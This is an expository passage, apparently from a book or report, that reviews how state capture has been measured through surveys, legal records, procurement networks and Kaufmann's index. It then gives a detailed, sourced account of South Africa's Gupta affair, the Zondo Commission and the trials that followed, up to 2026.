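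Hellman and colleagues attribute the poor returns in low-capture countries to institutional limits on lawmaking and to political competition. Under partial capture, a firm might buy a favourable decree and then lose the benefit in parliament or in court. The decree is worth more under wholesale capture, when votes, decrees and rulings are all for sale. The survey did not follow individual purchases, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

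In high-capture countries, 31 per cent of captor firms had opened a new plant, against 21 per cent of firms with neither captor status nor influence, and 73 per cent complained about anti-competitive practices, against 51 per cent. So the firms that paid were not all idle monopolists living off favours, and Hellman and colleagues describe them as oligarchs in embryo. But the sample was bound to contain more of these than established oligarchs, because it consisted mostly of small and medium-sized firms, and the large ones were disproportionately state-owned. Only 39 of the 552 Russian firms were large.

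The protection that captor firms bought seems to have worked. According to Hellman and Kaufmann, captor firms in high-capture countries were more than five times as likely as other firms to report that their property rights had become more secure, but the average firm's property rights there were much less secure than in low-capture countries. An official who sells protection has little reason to give it to everyone for free. Unprotected firms then have more reason to pay, and the survey found that firms with insecure property rights were more likely to become captors. A single honest firm cannot easily leave this cycle, because refusing to pay leaves it exposed while its competitors buy protection.

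Another possibility is that growth attracted the payments. Officials might pick out fast-growing firms and threaten them with a hostile law, in which case a manager who reported paying to shape legislation would be describing extortion. Hellman and colleagues reply that growth should then have produced influence as well as capture, yet of 343 firms with one or the other, only 21 had both. They also re-estimated the results using the part of capture that a firm's founding date and earlier insecurity could predict, reasoning that recent growth could not have caused either. The estimates barely changed. However, this method works only if a firm's age and insecurity affect its growth solely by making it more likely to pay, and both could easily affect growth in other ways, since a young firm, for example, may grow quickly because it started small.

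### The cost to other firms

Sales grew by 11.1 per cent over three years in high-capture countries and 21.4 per cent in low-capture ones. Hellman and colleagues based the claim in their summary, that capture reduced the growth of the whole enterprise sector by about ten percentage points, on this difference. Investment growth differed by about as much.

The ten-point figure is weaker evidence than the captor firms' advantage. Captor firms can be compared with other firms in the same country, which removes national differences such as a currency crisis or a war. To estimate how much capture harms a whole country, the researchers had to compare countries, so any national difference they had not measured could be mistaken for an effect of capture. Russia supplied more than a quarter of the firms in the high-capture group, and its 1998 financial crash fell within the three years. The low-capture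 group included Poland, Hungary and Slovenia, which were preparing to join the European Union. Capture may have contributed to some of these differences, but 22 countries are too few to separate its effect from those of other causes.

The same caution applies to the finding on civil liberties. Hellman and colleagues compared the capture index with Freedom House ratings, which run from 1 (freest) to 7 (least free). They fitted a curve on which capture first rises and then falls as countries become freer, with a peak near 3.8. Russia, Ukraine and Georgia, all rated 4.0, were close to the peak. On this curve, moving from 6 to 4 would raise the capture index by about 21 points, and moving from 4 to 2 would lower it by about 14. The English summary gives the improvement from completing a partial liberalisation as 15 to 30 points.

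Their explanation is that old checks on officials disappeared before new ones developed. The collapse of the Communist Party ended its supervision of officials and gave private firms the freedom to act on their own. Newspapers and civic groups able to expose a bought politician took longer to develop. Partial liberalisation therefore let firms buy politicians before there were enough people to watch them. The explanation is plausible, and Hellman and Kaufmann report that freer countries had less capture at any given pace of economic reform. Some countries are nevertheless far from the curve. Latvia had the same civil liberties rating as Hungary, 2.0, and a capture index of 30. Armenia had the same rating as Russia and an index of 7.

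### Counting favours in Russian laws

A manager's survey answer depends on memory, candour and what the manager counts as a significant effect. Irina Slinko, Evgeny Yakovlev and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya avoided these problems in *Laws for Sale* (2005) by using published laws. They studied 978 large firms in 73 Russian regions from 1992 to 2000, and counted the regional laws and regulations that gave particular firms preferential treatment, such as a tax break.

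They measured a firm's political power by its share of the favours. In their example, from the Omsk region, three firms received 3, 2 and 1 favours, so their shares were 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. To measure capture of the region, they squared the shares and added them up:

0.5² + 0.33² + 0.17² ≈ 0.39.

If one firm had received all six favours, the result would have been 1. Five firms with equal shares would give 0.2. Squaring gives more weight to the largest share, so the measure is high when a few firms receive most of the region's favours.

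This measures how concentrated the favours are, regardless of their number. Three firms with 300, 200 and 100 favours would also give 0.39, and a region that granted a single tax break in a year would score 1, the maximum. Kaufmann explains in his review of the field that the analysis therefore holds the total number of favours constant when comparing regions, and that the calculation covers the five most-favoured firms in each region.

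Politically powerful firms performed better in both the short and the long run. In regions where favours were more concentrated, firms without political power did worse, small businesses grew more slowly, the regional government's capacity to collect tax fell, and social programmes received a smaller share of public spending. However, Slinko, Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya did not detect an effect of capture on the growth of the regional economy as a whole.

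This seems to contradict the ten-point loss in the survey because the two studies averaged different things. The survey gave every firm equal weight, whereas a region's output depends mostly on its large firms. A region might have one favoured company that sells 50 a year and fifty small firms that sell 1 each. If the company grows by 10 per cent and the small firms shrink by 10 per cent, total sales stay at 100, but the average growth rate across the 51 firms is about minus 9.6 per cent. A survey of mostly small and medium-sized firms would record a slump, while the regional accounts would show no change.

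The studies also differed in the places they compared. The 73 Russian regions shared a central bank, a national parliament and a financial crisis, so if capture of the federal government held back every region equally, comparing them could not reveal it. The survey compared whole countries and so could detect national losses, but it could not separate them from the effects of other differences between countries such as Russia and Hungary. Regional growth is also erratic, so a modest loss might go undetected over nine years.

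Both studies found that firms without connections lose out, and this result is fairly secure because the methods were so different. The effect on total output remains unclear. The Russian result is discouraging in one respect for people trying to restrain a captor. It implies that a region can keep growing normally while its small businesses and tax collection deteriorate, so growth figures may not reveal the damage.

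Counting laws can mismeasure capture too. A favour that a region granted its largest employer to save jobs would count even if there was no bribe or pressure. A tax break worth millions may count no more than a trivial one. The method also depends on tracing each favour to its beneficiary, so researchers could easily overlook a rule written in general terms that only one company can satisfy, like the export rule in the original definition of capture.

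### Contracts in Hungary

In a 2016 study, which Kaufmann summarises, Mihály Fazekas and István János Tóth looked for state capture in Hungarian procurement announcements from 2009 to 2012. They gave each organisation a corruption risk score based on warning signs in its tenders, such as a deadline so short that only a bidder with advance notice could meet it. Then they mapped which public bodies bought from which suppliers and looked for dense clusters of high-risk organisations. They treated those clusters as the captured part of the state.

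The map is needed because risky contracts alone do not amount to capture. If ten public bodies run suspicious tenders and each buys from a different local firm, the most likely explanation is ten separate corrupt deals. If all ten buy from the same three firms, those firms may have some hold over the bodies, or all of them may answer to the same patron. Fazekas and colleagues later applied a similar method to Bulgaria.

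A network built from contract announcements can locate capture within a government, which a national score cannot. This detail is needed to distinguish partial capture, where one ministry is captured while another still works, from wholesale capture. But a short deadline may reflect an emergency or bad planning, and a cluster may form because only three firms in the country can build a bridge. The network also does not show who controls it. It omits contracts awarded without an announcement, and a captor able to rewrite procurement law could make more such contracts legal.

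### A ruling family's firms in Tunisia

After a revolution removed Tunisia's ruler, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, in 2011, the new authorities confiscated his family's businesses. The confiscation produced a list of the captor's companies, which researchers studying state capture rarely have. Bob Rijkers, Caroline Freund and Antonio Nucifora identified 220 of these companies and matched them to administrative tax records of output and profit. The World Bank issued an early version of the study in 2014 as *All in the Family*.

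Researchers asked whether Tunisia's rules on entering an industry followed the interests of President Ben Ali's family. Such rules might require a permit to open a business, or keep out foreign investors. If officials wrote them to protect the public, they would have no obvious reason to make them stricter in the industries where the president's relatives owned companies. According to Kaufmann, the evidence pointed to capture that benefited the family's firms over the last decade and a half of Ben Ali's rule.

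This study has better information about the captor than the Russian study and a clearer suspected mechanism, since the man whose family owned the firms also had power over the rules. Its main weakness is that the order of events is unclear. The relatives may have obtained protective rules for industries they were already in, or they may have moved into industries that were already protected, where profits were high and a connection helped in getting a permit. Either would be an abuse, but only the first involves buying or commanding a change in the law. The list may also omit companies the family held through friends or nominees.

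### Scoring 172 countries

Studies of this kind cover one country, or one region of the world, for a few years. Kaufmann set out to cover nearly all countries with his State Capture Index, which he published in 2024. It scores 172 countries from 1996 to 2022, in nine periods of three years. He collected no new data for it, and instead combined 19 existing variables into three components:

- capture of the rule of law, from ratings of corruption in the legislature, judiciary, executive and media, and of the independence of the high court;
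- capture of political access and policy, from ratings of vote buying, the disclosure of campaign donations, the political power of the rich, how widely leaders consult, how they justify their policies, and whether spending benefits the public or particular groups;
- conditions that favour capture, from general governance indicators and from the shares of income and wealth held by the richest 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

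The index averages three components, each expressed as a percentile rank in which 100 is the worst. A country ranked at 30, 60 and 90 would score 60. The score therefore measures a country's position relative to others, not the number of laws anyone bought.

Kaufmann mainly tested whether the index differs from ordinary measures of corruption. For 2020–2022, 78 of the 172 countries ranked at least ten percentile points higher or lower on capture than on corruption. The United States and Chile did substantially worse on capture, while Greece and Slovakia did worse on corruption. Rich and poor countries generally differed less on capture than on corruption, which Kaufmann takes as a sign that captors in rich countries prefer lawful means to bribes.

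That may be right, but some of the difference comes from how the index is built. Inequality makes up half of the third component, or about a sixth of the index. If two countries differed only in inequality, with one at the 90th percentile and the other at the 30th, their scores would be about ten points apart, the same gap that Kaufmann uses to separate capture from corruption. Great wealth gives people the means to capture a state, and may sometimes result from capture, but it does not show that they have captured it. A country where the rich are very rich but the courts regularly rule against them would get a worse score than it deserves.

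Autocracies tend to score high, and Kaufmann concedes that this is partly because of how he built the index. He counts an autocrat as a captor, so the index covers capture by the state's own rulers as well as by outsiders. He also suggests investigating whether heavily captured democracies are more likely to become autocracies. The index would be awkward to use for this because it includes ratings of judicial independence and political voice, which fall as a democracy decays. A rising score might therefore reflect the change it was supposed to predict.

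Between the first period and the last, 61 countries moved by at least ten points. These changes should also be read with caution because some of the underlying data had gaps. Kaufmann filled gaps of up to eight years using data from the years on either side and extended some series by up to four years at the ends. A sudden change inside such a gap would look gradual or not appear at all.

### What the measures miss

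Most of the country comparisons depend on people's judgement. Managers judged the effect of bought laws on their business, and the worldwide index relies heavily on ratings by country experts. Press coverage may lead both groups to think capture is worse in a country where newspapers freely report scandals than in one where nobody dares to print them. Managers who fear the authorities may also tell interviewers that all is well. To reduce the element of opinion, a 2002 round of the business survey asked managers to rate the influence of people close to political leaders and that of their own trade association. The difference between the two ratings, which Kaufmann and Hellman called crony bias, cancels out a manager's general tendency to rate high or low, but it does not help if the manager has no idea who influenced the law.

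Studies that don't rely on opinion have to find favours in records, but many favours leave no trace in laws or contracts. Kaufmann cites work by Asim Khwaja and Atif Mian, who found that politically connected firms borrowed 45 per cent more than others and had 50 per cent higher default rates at government banks. Such a loan appears in the bank's books as ordinary business. A favour may also be a penalty that a regulator decides not to impose. A study of American commercial banks from 2000 to 2015 found that those with more political influence were less likely to face formal enforcement action by their regulators. No document records the missing penalties, so researchers can only estimate how many there should have been.

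Even a well-documented favour may go to a firm because it is already successful. The economist Raymond Fisman avoided this problem in Indonesia by using rumours about President Suharto's health in his last years in power. A rumour that the president was ill did not change how well a company was run, but it threatened the value of knowing him. When such rumours spread, the shares of well-connected firms did worse than those of others, which suggested that much of their value came from the connection. The method needs a stock market, a single powerful patron and a run of bad news about him, so researchers can repeat it in few countries. It also measures only what investors thought a connection was worth, and does not show which officials or institutions had done the favours.

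Capture is hardest to measure where the captor has the most control. Belarus and Uzbekistan had among the lowest scores in the 1999 survey, 8 and 6, close to Slovenia's 7. The survey asked only about capture by firms, and in these two countries the private sector was small and rulers were so dominant that firms had little chance to buy laws. Hellman and colleagues did not conclude from the scores that the two were well governed. Kaufmann's index counts rulers as captors, but it still needs experts who know what goes on inside a closed government. Tax and ownership records would be better evidence, but a ruler who controls the state also controls those. In Tunisia, researchers could match the Ben Ali family's firms to their profits only after he had fallen from power.

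## South Africa: the judicial inquiry into the Gupta family

While Jacob Zuma was president of South Africa, from 2009 to 2018, three brothers from India, Ajay, Atul and Rajesh Gupta, gained influence over who ran its ministries and state companies, and took a share of what those companies spent. The brothers owned computer, mining and media businesses. Unlike in Tunisia, much of the evidence came out while the president was still in office. An ombudsman investigated Zuma, and the courts then made him appoint a judge to continue the investigation.

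### The commission and its evidence

The ombudsman, called the Public Protector, can investigate improper conduct by any official. Thuli Madonsela held the post for seven years and completed a report on the Guptas on 14 October 2016, her last day. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Zuma went to court to stop its publication and lost. The report came out on 2 November under the title *State of Capture*. Madonsela had lacked the time and money to investigate fully, so she directed Zuma to appoint a judicial commission led by a judge of the Chief Justice's choosing. Zuma challenged that order too and lost in December 2017. In January 2018 he appointed Raymond Zondo, the Deputy Chief Justice, to lead the commission.

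The Zondo Commission could summon witnesses, demand documents and search premises. It heard more than 300 witnesses. Malay Mail (2022) reported more than 400 days of testimony and about 5,600 pages of findings, which came out in stages between January and June 2022.

A commission of inquiry reports to the president and may recommend that prosecutors act, but it cannot convict anyone. Prosecutors must prove each charge beyond reasonable doubt in an ordinary court, and the inquiry's rules generally barred them from using a witness's self-incriminating answers against that witness. This protection probably persuaded some people to testify, but it also made later trials harder.

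The commission tested the evidence it heard. Vytjie Mentor, a member of parliament for the governing African National Congress (ANC), said that in October 2010 Ajay Gupta offered her the post of Minister of Public Enterprises, who oversees the largest state companies. In return, she said, she was to have the national airline drop its route to India. Ajay Gupta denied this in affidavits but would not testify. The Zondo Commission's *Part VI, Vol. 3* states that evidence should not be accepted merely because no other witness contradicts it, and compares Mentor's account with her flights on the day of the alleged offer and with the layout of the Guptas' compound in Saxonwold, a suburb of Johannesburg. The commission's findings deserve more weight than a newspaper's allegations but less than a conviction.

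### Choosing ministers

Atul Gupta came to South Africa in 1993, and the family built up a computer business. The brothers befriended Zuma before he became president, and his son Duduzane became their business partner. Duduzane Zuma held an indirect stake of nearly 13 per cent in Tegeta, a coal company at the centre of the case, because he owned 45 per cent of a firm that held 28.53 per cent of its shares. The president's family could therefore profit from a state contract without anyone paying a bribe, which makes the arrangement hard to fit into the original definition of capture.

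In 2010 Themba Maseko ran the government's communications office, which had about R600 million a year to spend on media. He testified that Zuma phoned to ask him to help the Guptas, and that Ajay Gupta then demanded government advertising for the family's new newspaper, *The New Age*. Maseko refused and lost his job a few months later.

A South African president appoints and dismisses ministers without a vote in parliament. In late 2010 Zuma removed Barbara Hogan as Minister of Public Enterprises and gave the post to Malusi Gigaba. Fikile Mbalula later told ANC leaders that the Guptas had informed him of his promotion to sports minister before Zuma did. This suggests that the family was close to the president's decisions, but it does not prove that they made the appointment.

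The evidence is stronger for the finance ministry, which could block large spending plans. Mcebisi Jonas, the deputy finance minister, testified that in October 2015 one of the brothers offered him R600 million, then about $45 million, to become finance minister and work with the family. Jonas refused. In December Zuma dismissed the finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, and appointed Des van Rooyen, a little-known member of parliament. The commission found Jonas's account credible and accepted that the Guptas were behind Nene's replacement, according to The Economist's *The rot that spread*. The Guptas denied offering Jonas anything.

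Zuma denied that the family had chosen his ministers. Testifying in July 2019, he called the Guptas friends, said he had done nothing unlawful with them, and described the accusations as part of a decades-old plot by foreign intelligence agencies. He later refused to return for further questioning. The Zondo Commission called his reasons for refusing "spurious", and said the same of those given by the Guptas, all of whom had left the country.

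### Boards and contracts

A friendly minister was useful mainly because ministers choose the people who run state companies. The Zondo Commission's *Part IV, Vol. 3* explains that the Minister of Public Enterprises has the exclusive power to appoint directors at Eskom, which generates most of the country's electricity. The directors oversee the executives, who decide what to buy and from whom. A captor with influence over the president could therefore use these appointments to influence purchases without bribing each purchasing manager.

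Eskom received a largely new board in December 2014. Three months later the board suspended four senior executives. Brian Molefe soon arrived from the state freight company, Transnet, as acting chief executive, and Transnet's finance chief, Anoj Singh, followed him. The suspensions had made room to move people who had been useful at one company to another.

In the earliest schemes, in the Free State and North-West provinces, the Guptas and local officials would devise a project from which the family could take money directly, according to the Zondo Commission. On 31 October 2011 the Free State agriculture department hired Nulane, a company owned by Iqbal Sharma, without competitive bidding. Sharma was a Gupta associate who also sat on Transnet's board. According to prosecutors, the department paid Nulane R24.9 million for a study, and Nulane paid the accounting firm Deloitte R1.5 million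 to do the work. That would have left Nulane with about 94 per cent of the money.

Stealing this way requires a fictitious or overpriced project, which an auditor may notice. Later schemes relied on suppliers of real products. The supplier hired a Gupta-linked firm as an adviser or local partner, paid it part of the contract's value, and recovered the cost by charging the state company a higher price. The state received its cranes, software or trains, and the kickback looked like an ordinary business expense.

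The Guptas hid the money in increasingly elaborate ways. At first, their companies sent the proceeds straight to other family companies in the United Arab Emirates, circulated them through foreign accounts and brought some back to South Africa. Between 2013 and 2017, they also used four successive laundering networks inside South Africa and another in Hong Kong and mainland China.

Tegeta's coal contracts show how much control of a buyer could be worth. In 2016 Tegeta bought the Optimum mine, which had been losing money on a contract to supply Eskom's Hendrina power station. The newspaper City Press reported that Eskom paid R174 a ton under that contract but gave Tegeta a second contract to supply 1.2 million tons to another power station at R470 a ton before transport. At the Hendrina price, that coal would have cost R209 million instead of R564 million. City Press alleged that Tegeta was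 diverting coal from the cheaper contract to the more expensive one. Eskom denied giving Tegeta special treatment, and the family's holding company said it had only a small share of the business.

Eskom, Tegeta's main customer, also paid it R659 million in advance for coal, just as Tegeta needed money to complete its R2.15 billion purchase of the mine. Eskom had in effect helped pay for the acquisition. The commission concluded that the proceeds of crime had funded it almost entirely. Jabu Mabuza, who became Eskom's chairman in 2018, told the inquiry he had learnt that corruption worked through procurement.

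### The purchase of 1,064 locomotives

Transnet's order for 1,064 locomotives was the largest deal in the affair, and it shows how the appointments, the price and the kickback depended on each other.

Gigaba installed a new Transnet board soon after becoming minister. In December 2010 *The New Age* reported that Molefe would be the next chief executive, and he took the post in February 2011. Sharma later chaired the board committee that dealt with large purchases. By the time Transnet ordered the trains, several of the people in a position to object were close to the Guptas.

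The company also hired outside advisers. In the criminal case over the purchase, the State alleges that the financial firm Regiments Capital was improperly brought into an advisory contract led by the consultancy McKinsey, and that this inflated the contract by more than R305 million (Mabasa, 2026, *Molefe, Singh lose bid to have multibillion-rand Transnet corruption case struck off*). An adviser can be more valuable to a captor than its fee suggests because it helps produce the calculations that make a price look reasonable.

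In 2013 Transnet's board approved an estimated cost of R38.6 billion for locomotives. By March 2014, when the company signed contracts with four manufacturers, the cost had risen to R54.5 billion. The average price of a locomotive rose 41 per cent in less than a year, from about R36 million to R51 million. The commission found that the original estimate had already allowed for inflation and exchange-rate changes, although management argued that it had left them out.

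Four companies shared the order: China South Rail (359 locomotives), Bombardier (240), General Electric (233) and China North Rail (232). China South Rail had agreed to pay around a fifth of the value of its contract, or about R10 million on a locomotive priced at R50 million, to Tequesta, a Hong Kong company belonging to Salim Essa, a close associate of the Guptas. Under the agreement, Tequesta did not have to prove it had done any work, because the award of the contract would count as proof. This term is unusually direct evidence of how state capture worked. A genuine consultant may earn a success fee, but few clients would give up the right to ask what the consultant had done.

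Transnet then agreed to pay China North Rail R647 million for moving its assembly work from Pretoria to Durban. China North Rail paid part of this to a small firm named Bex, and the commission traced the money Bex received into one of the laundering networks.

*The Enablers*, by the campaign groups Open Secrets and Shadow World Investigations (2020), says the cost of the locomotives was increased by R16 billion to make room for kickbacks. Some of the increase may have had other causes, since the rand weakened during the negotiations. Kickbacks at the agreed rate on China South Rail's R18 billion contract would also come to less than R4 billion. If most of the increase was avoidable, Transnet lost far more than the captors gained from that contract, because the inflated price also enriched manufacturers and gave managers no reason to bargain.

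The commission called events at Transnet from 2010 to 2017 a "systematic scheme" to gain corrupt control of the company, as quoted in the Mail & Guardian. Molefe, Singh and their co-accused are contesting the criminal charges, and no court has convicted them over the locomotives.

### Disabling the investigators

Contracts on this scale leave evidence in tax returns, bank records and police files, and over the same years the people who might have investigated that evidence lost their jobs.

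The South African Revenue Service (SARS) had a good international reputation and staff skilled at investigating organised crime. That skill made it a target for those engaged in state capture, according to the Mail & Guardian's report of the commission's findings. In September 2014, Zuma appointed his ally Tom Moyane to run SARS. Before the appointment, the local head of the American consultancy Bain & Company had met Zuma repeatedly and worked with Moyane on plans for the agency. Moyane then hired Bain to restructure it.

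Judge Robert Nugent led a separate inquiry into the tax service in 2018. The Nugent Commission's *The Seizing of SARS* describes a "premeditated offensive" that Bain's local office planned so that Moyane could take control. In the commission's view, Moyane wanted power over the agency and Bain wanted fees. The agency could stop working even if neither shared the other's aim or that of the Guptas.

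Moyane pushed out long-serving managers, promoted more compliant people and broke up units that enforced the tax laws. More than 2,000 experienced managers and investigators left, according to the Daily Maverick (2022). A reorganisation can do more lasting damage than a bribed decision because the next commissioner inherits an agency without people who know how to run investigations. Open Secrets and Shadow World Investigations link the attack to a R100 billion fall in tax revenue, but that figure is harder to defend as an estimate of the damage because economic growth was also weak.

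Bain & Company told the financial news service Moonstone that it was "deeply sorry" but had not set out to harm the South African Revenue Service (SARS). It rejected the finding that its staff had knowingly taken part in such an effort. It says it repaid its SARS fees with interest in November 2018. The Nugent Commission had no evidence that the parent company in Boston was complicit.

In December 2014 the police minister suspended Anwa Dramat, head of the Hawks, the police unit that investigates serious corruption, and Berning Ntlemeza took over. In March 2015 the minister also suspended Robert McBride, who ran the independent body that investigates police misconduct. The courts eventually undid much of this. In September 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that the minister could not suspend the head of McBride's body on his own authority. In March 2017 a lower court set aside Ntlemeza's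 appointment, more than two years after he began leading the Hawks.

The director of public prosecutions has a ten-year term, which ought to make the holder hard to influence. In 2015 Zuma paid Mxolisi Nxasana to leave after less than two years, with a settlement of R17.3 million from public funds. Under his successor, Shaun Abrahams, prosecutors charged Pravin Gordhan, a finance minister who was resisting the Guptas, with fraud in October 2016 and withdrew the charge within weeks. In 2018 the Constitutional Court declared both Nxasana's settlement and Abrahams's appointment invalid.

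The intelligence agency might have warned the government much earlier. Three of its senior officials wanted to look into the Guptas around 2011, and all three left after clashing with their minister. The Economist reports that the commission concluded Zuma had discouraged the agency from investigating early concerns. The commission also found that the agency ran partisan operations for parts of the ANC and withdrew vast amounts of cash without accounting for it.

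All these bodies had separate offices and legal powers, but their leaders owed their jobs to the president or to ministers he had chosen. The bodies were therefore likely to fail together, as in the model of checks that share one appointing power.

Parliament had the authority to intervene but chose not to for several years. The ANC's large majority allowed it "effectively to control oversight of the Executive", according to the Zondo Commission's *Part VI, Vol. 2*. In September 2016 the National Assembly rejected an opposition motion to set up a special committee on state capture. The committee responsible for state companies agreed to hold an inquiry only in May 2017. Most of its members belonged to the ANC, whose leaders decided who would be a candidate at the next election. This gave those members reason enough to keep quiet even without bribes, and no one has established that all the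 committee's members were bribed.

### What the commission counted

According to the Mail & Guardian's *R57-billion* (2022), the commission found that state capture tainted R57.3 billion of public spending and that the Gupta enterprise received at least R15.5 billion. Transnet accounted for about R41 billion, or 72 per cent, of the tainted spending, and Eskom for the next largest amount. The Conversation's *State capture in South Africa* gives the same share for Transnet.

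Tainted spending is the value of contracts that the commission connected to the scheme, not the amount stolen. If a company pays R50 million for a locomotive and R10 million of that is a kickback, the full R50 million is tainted, although the company still has a locomotive. The Guptas received 27 per cent of tainted spending, but this does not measure the loss either, because a supplier may have kept part of an inflated price.

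The figures also exclude losses outside the contracts, such as the tax that a weakened SARS failed to collect and the cost to businesses of power cuts and a shortage of trains. By 2022–23 Transnet was carrying about a third less freight by rail than five years earlier. Cable theft and poor maintenance contributed to the decline, as did a dispute over spare parts with the Chinese manufacturer that left many of the new locomotives idle.

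### The checks that held

Zuma had appointed Madonsela in 2009, but appointing her did not guarantee him a compliant Public Protector. Her seven-year term could not be renewed, so she had no second term to lose by offending him. Removing her would have required the votes of two-thirds of the National Assembly, or 267 of its 400 members. The ANC fell short of that number throughout her term, with 264 seats when Zuma took office and 249 after the 2014 election.

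In March 2016, in a case about public money spent on Zuma's private home, the Constitutional Court ruled that the Public Protector's remedies are binding unless a court sets them aside. The ruling made it much harder for Zuma to ignore Public Protector Thuli Madonsela's instruction to appoint a commission. But the office's security of tenure also protected her successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane. Courts overturned several of Mkhwebane's reports, including one on a Free State dairy project that had channelled money to the Guptas, but parliament did not remove her until 2023.

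The courts were hard to capture because no single appointment would have given control of them. A commission of judges, lawyers and politicians screens candidates for the bench, judges serve long terms, and several judges hear an appeal together. Anyone with a sufficient interest can also bring a constitutional case, so opposition parties and civic groups could challenge an appointment in court even when state prosecutors did nothing. But this process was slow, and the ruling that Nxasana's removal was unlawful came three years after he left and six months after Zuma resigned.

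The Zondo Commission titled its account of the finance ministry "The Attempted Capture of the National Treasury" (*Part IV, Vol. 1*). Treasury officials could refuse to approve spending, and investors paid close attention to who ran the ministry. When Zuma replaced Nene with van Rooyen, the rand and bank shares fell sharply. Dismissing a tax commissioner would not have moved markets this way. Bankers and senior ANC figures pressed Zuma to reverse the decision, and after four days he gave the job to Gordhan. This protected the Treasury only until March 2017, when Zuma dismissed both Gordhan and Jonas.

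Journalists had reported on the family for years, but they obtained far better evidence in mid-2017, when two whistleblowers supplied a copy of a hard drive holding well over 100,000 emails from the Guptas' businesses. The investigative group amaBhungane, the Daily Maverick and News24 jointly investigated the emails and published the results under the name GuptaLeaks. The family, which owned a newspaper and a television channel and had benefited from state advertising, tried to influence the press. But to stop the stories, it would have had to silence several newsrooms at once, and even then someone could have published from another copy. The whistleblowers left South Africa for their safety before the stories appeared.

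Between December 2015 and April 2016, the four largest private banks closed the accounts of the Gupta family's main companies, a service the family could not get from a minister. Ministers asked to meet the banks about the closures, and Madonsela's report listed possible interference by Zuma and his cabinet among the matters to investigate. Banks that keep suspicious clients risk penalties at home and losing the foreign banks that handle their international payments. The banks probably had more to lose by keeping the Guptas as clients than by annoying the president. However, the same banks had handled the companies' money for years, and an Indian state bank continued to serve the companies into 2018.

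None of these bodies could remove Zuma, but Parliament could. He survived a vote of no confidence there in August 2017 by 198 votes to 177. The ballot was secret, and at least two dozen ANC members must have voted against him. Secrecy reduced the party's hold over its members, as Dal Bó's model of committees would suggest, but too few defected to remove him.

The ANC held the decisive vote in December 2017, when Zuma's term as party leader was ending. Cyril Ramaphosa defeated Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, a former minister and Zuma's former wife, by 2,440 votes to 2,261. If 90 delegates had switched sides, she would have won. The party's new leadership made Zuma resign in February 2018, and the power to make appointments passed to Ramaphosa. The ANC had lost Johannesburg and other cities in local elections in 2016, so its delegates had reason to worry about voters as well as corruption.

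The strength of South Africa's institutions may only partly explain the outcome. The Conversation's article credits them, along with civic groups and the country's democratic culture, but adds that the Guptas took so much, so quickly, that the companies they depended on began to collapse. The scheme might have lasted longer if they had been more patient. Judges, journalists and banks had exposed it and made it harder to sustain, but the party vote was narrow, and under a president friendly to the family there might have been few prosecutors willing to use the evidence.

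### One family or a wider system

Some critics object that an inquiry built around the Guptas made state capture look like the work of a few foreigners and a bad president. The objection calls for caution, because the Guptas' own public relations firm had promoted a version of it to deflect attention from them. But it also has a basis independent of that campaign, since the commission had to take the Public Protector's report as its guide, and that report concerned one family.

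Much of the scheme depended on respectable firms. Open Secrets and Shadow World Investigations submitted *The Enablers* to the inquiry to draw attention to the bankers, accountants and lawyers who profited from the scheme. They note that four firms audit 98 per cent of large companies on the British and American stock exchanges, which makes it difficult for clients to punish any of them by switching auditors. Peter Hain, a British peer who grew up in South Africa, told the inquiry that capture had relied on "the massive complicity of international financial and other institutions". His evidence came mainly from public sources and added few new facts.

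Business influence over South African politics began long before the Guptas. In 1999 the government agreed to buy warships and aircraft from European manufacturers, and in 2005 a court convicted Zuma's financial adviser, Schabir Shaik, of corruption partly connected with the deal. Prosecutors have charged Zuma in the same affair, and he denies wrongdoing. Critics argue that mining and financial companies shaped economic policy during and after apartheid. If they are right, the commission, which looked mainly at contracts between 2009 and 2018, would have missed most of this influence.

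The inquiry also looked beyond the Guptas. Its terms of reference covered contracts that benefited "any other family, individual or corporate entity", and it investigated the technology company EOH and Bosasa, a contractor that had bribed officials to win prison catering work. Bosasa's chief executive had also given R500,000 to Ramaphosa's campaign for the ANC leadership. The Constitutional Court later rejected a finding that Ramaphosa had misled parliament about the donation, but the campaign's other donors remained largely secret. Private money thus helped pay for the leadership contest that ended the Guptas' influence. This does not show that Ramaphosa's donors captured the state, which would require evidence of what they received in return.

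### Trials since the inquiry

In June 2021 the Constitutional Court sentenced Zuma to 15 months in prison for contempt after he defied its order to appear before the commission. More than 300 people died in the riots that followed his arrest. He served about two months before the prison service released him on medical parole. In the 2024 election a new party he led came third, and the ANC lost its national majority for the first time.

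Police in Dubai arrested Atul and Rajesh Gupta in June 2022, but a court there refused to extradite them to South Africa in February 2023. It held that the United Arab Emirates had jurisdiction over the money-laundering charge, and that South Africa had cancelled the warrant for fraud and corruption. South African officials disputed this. Press reports since then have generally placed the two in the Emirates. Police in India arrested their brother Ajay in an unrelated case in May 2024.

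Weeks after the failure in Dubai became public, a judge in the Free State acquitted the accused in the Nulane case, finding the State's evidence inadequate. The Supreme Court of Appeal overturned the acquittals in 2025 because of legal errors at the trial, which allowed prosecutors to bring the case again. The contract dates from 2011, so witnesses at any new trial will be testifying about events about 15 years old.

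Prosecutors had more success in October 2026, when a court convicted two directors and several companies linked to the Guptas of fraud and money laundering involving R107.5 million (Nemakonde, 2026, *Two directors, Gupta-linked companies convicted of R107.5m fraud, money laundering*). The sum is less than 1 per cent of what the commission said the Gupta enterprise received. Sentencing was due on 1 December, but the High Court postponed it to 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Gupta-linked R107m convicts must wait until 2027 for sentencing*).

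The locomotive case first came to court in 2022 and has not reached trial. Molefe, Singh, the former Transnet chief executive Siyabonga Gama and their co-accused asked the court to strike it off the roll, arguing that four years of delay and disputes over terabytes of electronic evidence had harmed their defence. Mabasa reports that Judge Matodzi Brian Nemavhidi refused on 26 November 2026. He found that the State was not solely to blame for the delay, ordered the State to give the defence a searchable platform for the evidence, and postponed the case to 18 January 2027.

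The commission also recommended an independent agency to prevent and investigate corruption in public procurement, through which most of the money had left the state. In August 2026, more than four years later, the agency still did not exist.

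## Russia in the 1990s: what the privatisation records show

In Russia in the 1990s, the president seemed to depend on the businessmen, whereas the Guptas depended on a president who could hire and dismiss most of the people able to stop them. A few Russian bankers acquired large oil and metals companies from the state at auctions they ran themselves, then helped an unpopular president win re-election. One of them, Boris Berezovsky, told the Financial Times in 1996 that he and six others controlled half the economy. Much of this story has since been tested against share prices and company accounts, and in an English court case, and only part of it has held up.

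### A government short of money

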